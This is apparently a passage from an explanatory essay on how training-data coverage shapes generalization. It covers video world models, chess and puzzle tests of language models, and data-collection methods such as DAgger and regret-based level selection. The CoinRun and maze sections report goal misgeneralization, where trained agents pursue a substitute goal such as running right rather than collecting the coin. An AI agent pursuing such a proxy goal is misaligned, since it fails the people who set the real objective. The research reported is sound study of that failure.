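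The network has an encoder for pictures and a predictor for what happens next. Balanced sampling for the encoder alone improved predictions by 0.42 decibels over the original network. Balanced sampling for both parts, with the same amount of extra training, improved them by 0.88 decibels. A gain of one decibel means roughly 20% less squared error. The predictions also became more sensitive to the chosen action, almost entirely because of balancing the predictor's data. Since the videos were the same, the difference must come from how often each task appeared. Hansen and Wang's view that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem goes further than these results, since balanced sampling reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

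### A coin at the end of the level

Coverage can also affect which goal an agent pursues. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agents learned by trial and error from the game's picture and earned a reward only for reaching the coin. The coin was at the right end of every training level.

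When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Training on the 100,000 levels had taught it to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behavior in all of them. When the researchers made the end wall passable in another test, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it evidently wasn't trying to reach the wall either.

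Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in mazes where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region near the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

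*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. It used three kinds of maze in which a mouse could learn either the real goal or a substitute.

| Real goal | Substitute goal | Share of levels that had to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | about 10% |
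| Reach the cheese | Go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | about 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | about 10% |

The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share can fail. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the separating levels make up 1% of training, an agent that always follows the substitute loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can end with such an agent. Training on expert chess games has a similar weakness, because confusing bad moves with illegal ones barely raises the loss.

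### Language models on unfamiliar problems

Researchers usually can't vary a large language model's training data, so they vary the test problems. The 2024 taxi study also tested eight language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the clues so far. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only the order A, B, C, as do "C is in seat 3" and "A is two seats away from C". A consistent model should accept the same further clues after either pair.

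GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53, and no model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall. These results, now dated, show that a model could solve a task without treating equivalent histories alike, but they don't show how often later models do so.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the complete rules of 35 games in a formal logical language. Each model had to write out the next state, given the current state and the players' moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every fact right in 95.6% of cases on average, compared with 31.3% for Llama 3.3, an older open model. Listing all the legal actions was harder, and accuracy fell over longer sequences. If errors were independent, an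 accuracy of 95.6% per step would leave about 64% of ten-step sequences free of errors.

A model that relied only on shortcuts for familiar games would be unlikely to do so well on 35 different sets of rules. Because some of the games, such as chess and checkers, are well known, Świechowski and colleagues also replaced meaningful names like "cell" and "capture" with neutral or random words. Three of the four models did well in most of the study's settings. The task still differs from learning Othello from transcripts, because the model receives the rules and only has to apply them.

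Unusual chess positions test rules that the model has to remember. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a large database of master games.
- Near-familiar positions arise after 20 random half-moves and don't occur in the database.
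- Assembled positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The models received the whole position, so they didn't have to track earlier moves. All of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, they played assembled positions about as weakly as if they had picked legal moves at random.

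Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence of poor generalization, because the rules are the same in every position. Assembled positions may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, since scattered pieces leave kings exposed and a player in check has few legal moves. The near-familiar positions mostly avoid this difficulty, but the worst problems occurred in the assembled ones.

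The wording of a problem can also affect how well models solve it. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same underlying problems in plain form and inside a story. Most models did worse with the story, but Claude 4.5 did only slightly worse at any difficulty level. All the models were best at deduction and weaker at finding a pattern or an explanation from partial evidence. The paper suggests that training on mathematics and code favors deduction, which would be an effect of coverage. It doesn't test this by changing the training data.

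These tests don't show how well newer models would do. Chess play improved with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, but the gains became smaller, especially in unfamiliar positions.

### What web text covers

People who write on the web usually have a purpose, but their purposes and levels of skill vary widely, so web text resembles neither random walks nor championship games. A chess forum, for example, contains grandmasters' games, beginners' blunders, puzzles and arguments about the rules.

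Such text can also contain explicit rules. One sentence about castling can replace thousands of games that illustrate it. A comment that a move is illegal provides a labeled invalid example, which Gold's learner never received and game transcripts lack.

People write far more about some cases than others. Chess openings appear in books, databases and discussions, while almost every position from the middle of a game appears nowhere. The web therefore covers many subjects but covers the cases within many of them unevenly. This may also explain why some language models added numbers with a collection of heuristics. Developers rarely publish the full training data, so outsiders can only estimate how common a case is. Pleiss and colleagues therefore use a database of master games as a stand-in for the training data.

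### Reasoning steps and tools

A model that writes out its reasoning can put the current state into its own input. It then only has to make one update at a time, as in the program traces that listed every variable after each line. This makes long problems easier, but every written step must still be correct.

In the chess study, reasoning improved play in both familiar and unfamiliar positions, but each additional token of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar ones. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) tested 25 models on visual puzzles and found that longer reasoning helped across model families, though it helped GPT-5.6-Sol more than some weaker models. The paper suggests that the weaker models sometimes misread the picture at the start, and that more reasoning can't always correct the mistake.

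Tools can take over part of the task. A chess program can store the board and list the legal moves, so the model only has to choose one. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small language model with extra chess training made legal moves 96.9% of the time when it received such a list and 66.3% when it didn't. With reliable tools, an agent can follow the rules in states that its training data never covered, even if its network hasn't learned those rules. The network still has to choose the right tool and describe the problem to it correctly, and it can fail at either on unfamiliar inputs.

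### The price of broad data

Random data looked best in the taxi study, where a wrong turn did no harm. But a robot that acts at random may damage itself or injure someone. DAgger has this problem in its early rounds, when a poorly trained policy has to act so that the expert can label the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues also note that early policies visit states that won't matter once the policy improves, so some of the expert's labels are wasted.

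To measure how useful a fixed number of recordings is, Hansen and Wang trained their video model further on ten new tasks, with 50 recordings per task from different sources. A planning program then used the model's predictions to choose actions. The table gives the program's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of recordings | Gain in prediction quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
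| No further training | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by warning signs | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The gain measures how much better the model predicts than a baseline that repeats the last frame. Training on random actions made the predictions far better but the planning slightly worse than before. Random actions probably seldom reach the states that matter for completing a task. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. The prediction test also used expert and human recordings, which favors training on those sources.

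Recordings of people playing freely gave the best predictions of any single source and tied with the expert's recordings on the tasks. They are purposeful but varied, since people try things that an expert has no reason to do.

The size of a state space also limits how much of it training data can cover. Chess has about 10⁴³ positions, according to the estimate Pleiss and colleagues cite. A training set with a trillion different positions would contain one in 10³¹ of them. That share is negligible however the positions are sampled, so a network has to learn rules that carry over from the positions it sees to new ones.

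### Mixed and targeted collection

Staying close to expert behavior and adding variation around it can reduce these drawbacks. *Beyond Validation Loss* describes a method called DART, which slightly disturbs the expert's actions during recording. The expert has to correct each disturbance, so the data include recoveries from small errors without an untrained policy ever taking control. DAgger can also start with the expert in control much of the time and gradually hand over to the learned policy.

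Synthetic data can also help. *Beyond Validation Loss* trained a network to generate new camera images with matching actions, which made up half of the training examples. On a difficult assembly task, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose from below 10% to about 80%. The generated examples came from the same demonstrations, so they probably helped more by discouraging memorization than by adding unfamiliar states.

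Targeted collection looks for cases where the current model fails. In Hansen and Wang's method, the video model simulates several possible action sequences, and the program carries out the one with the strongest warning signs of failure. With 50 recordings per task and no expert, this reached about 90% of the score achieved with expert recordings. However, the method sends the agent towards states that the model predicts poorly, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot.

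Abdel Sadek and colleagues prioritize training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A level where the mouse runs to an empty corner has high regret, so training repeats it more often. In the maze with cheese near a corner, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1% of levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most advanced method worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels they tested.

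That method used a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is seldom possible in real tasks. When it had to estimate this reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. The agent rarely achieved a high reward on the important levels by chance, so the method underestimated the reward possible there. All these methods also need a reliable reward in the rare cases. When no training level separated the two goals, regret could help only if the program could create such levels by editing existing ones.
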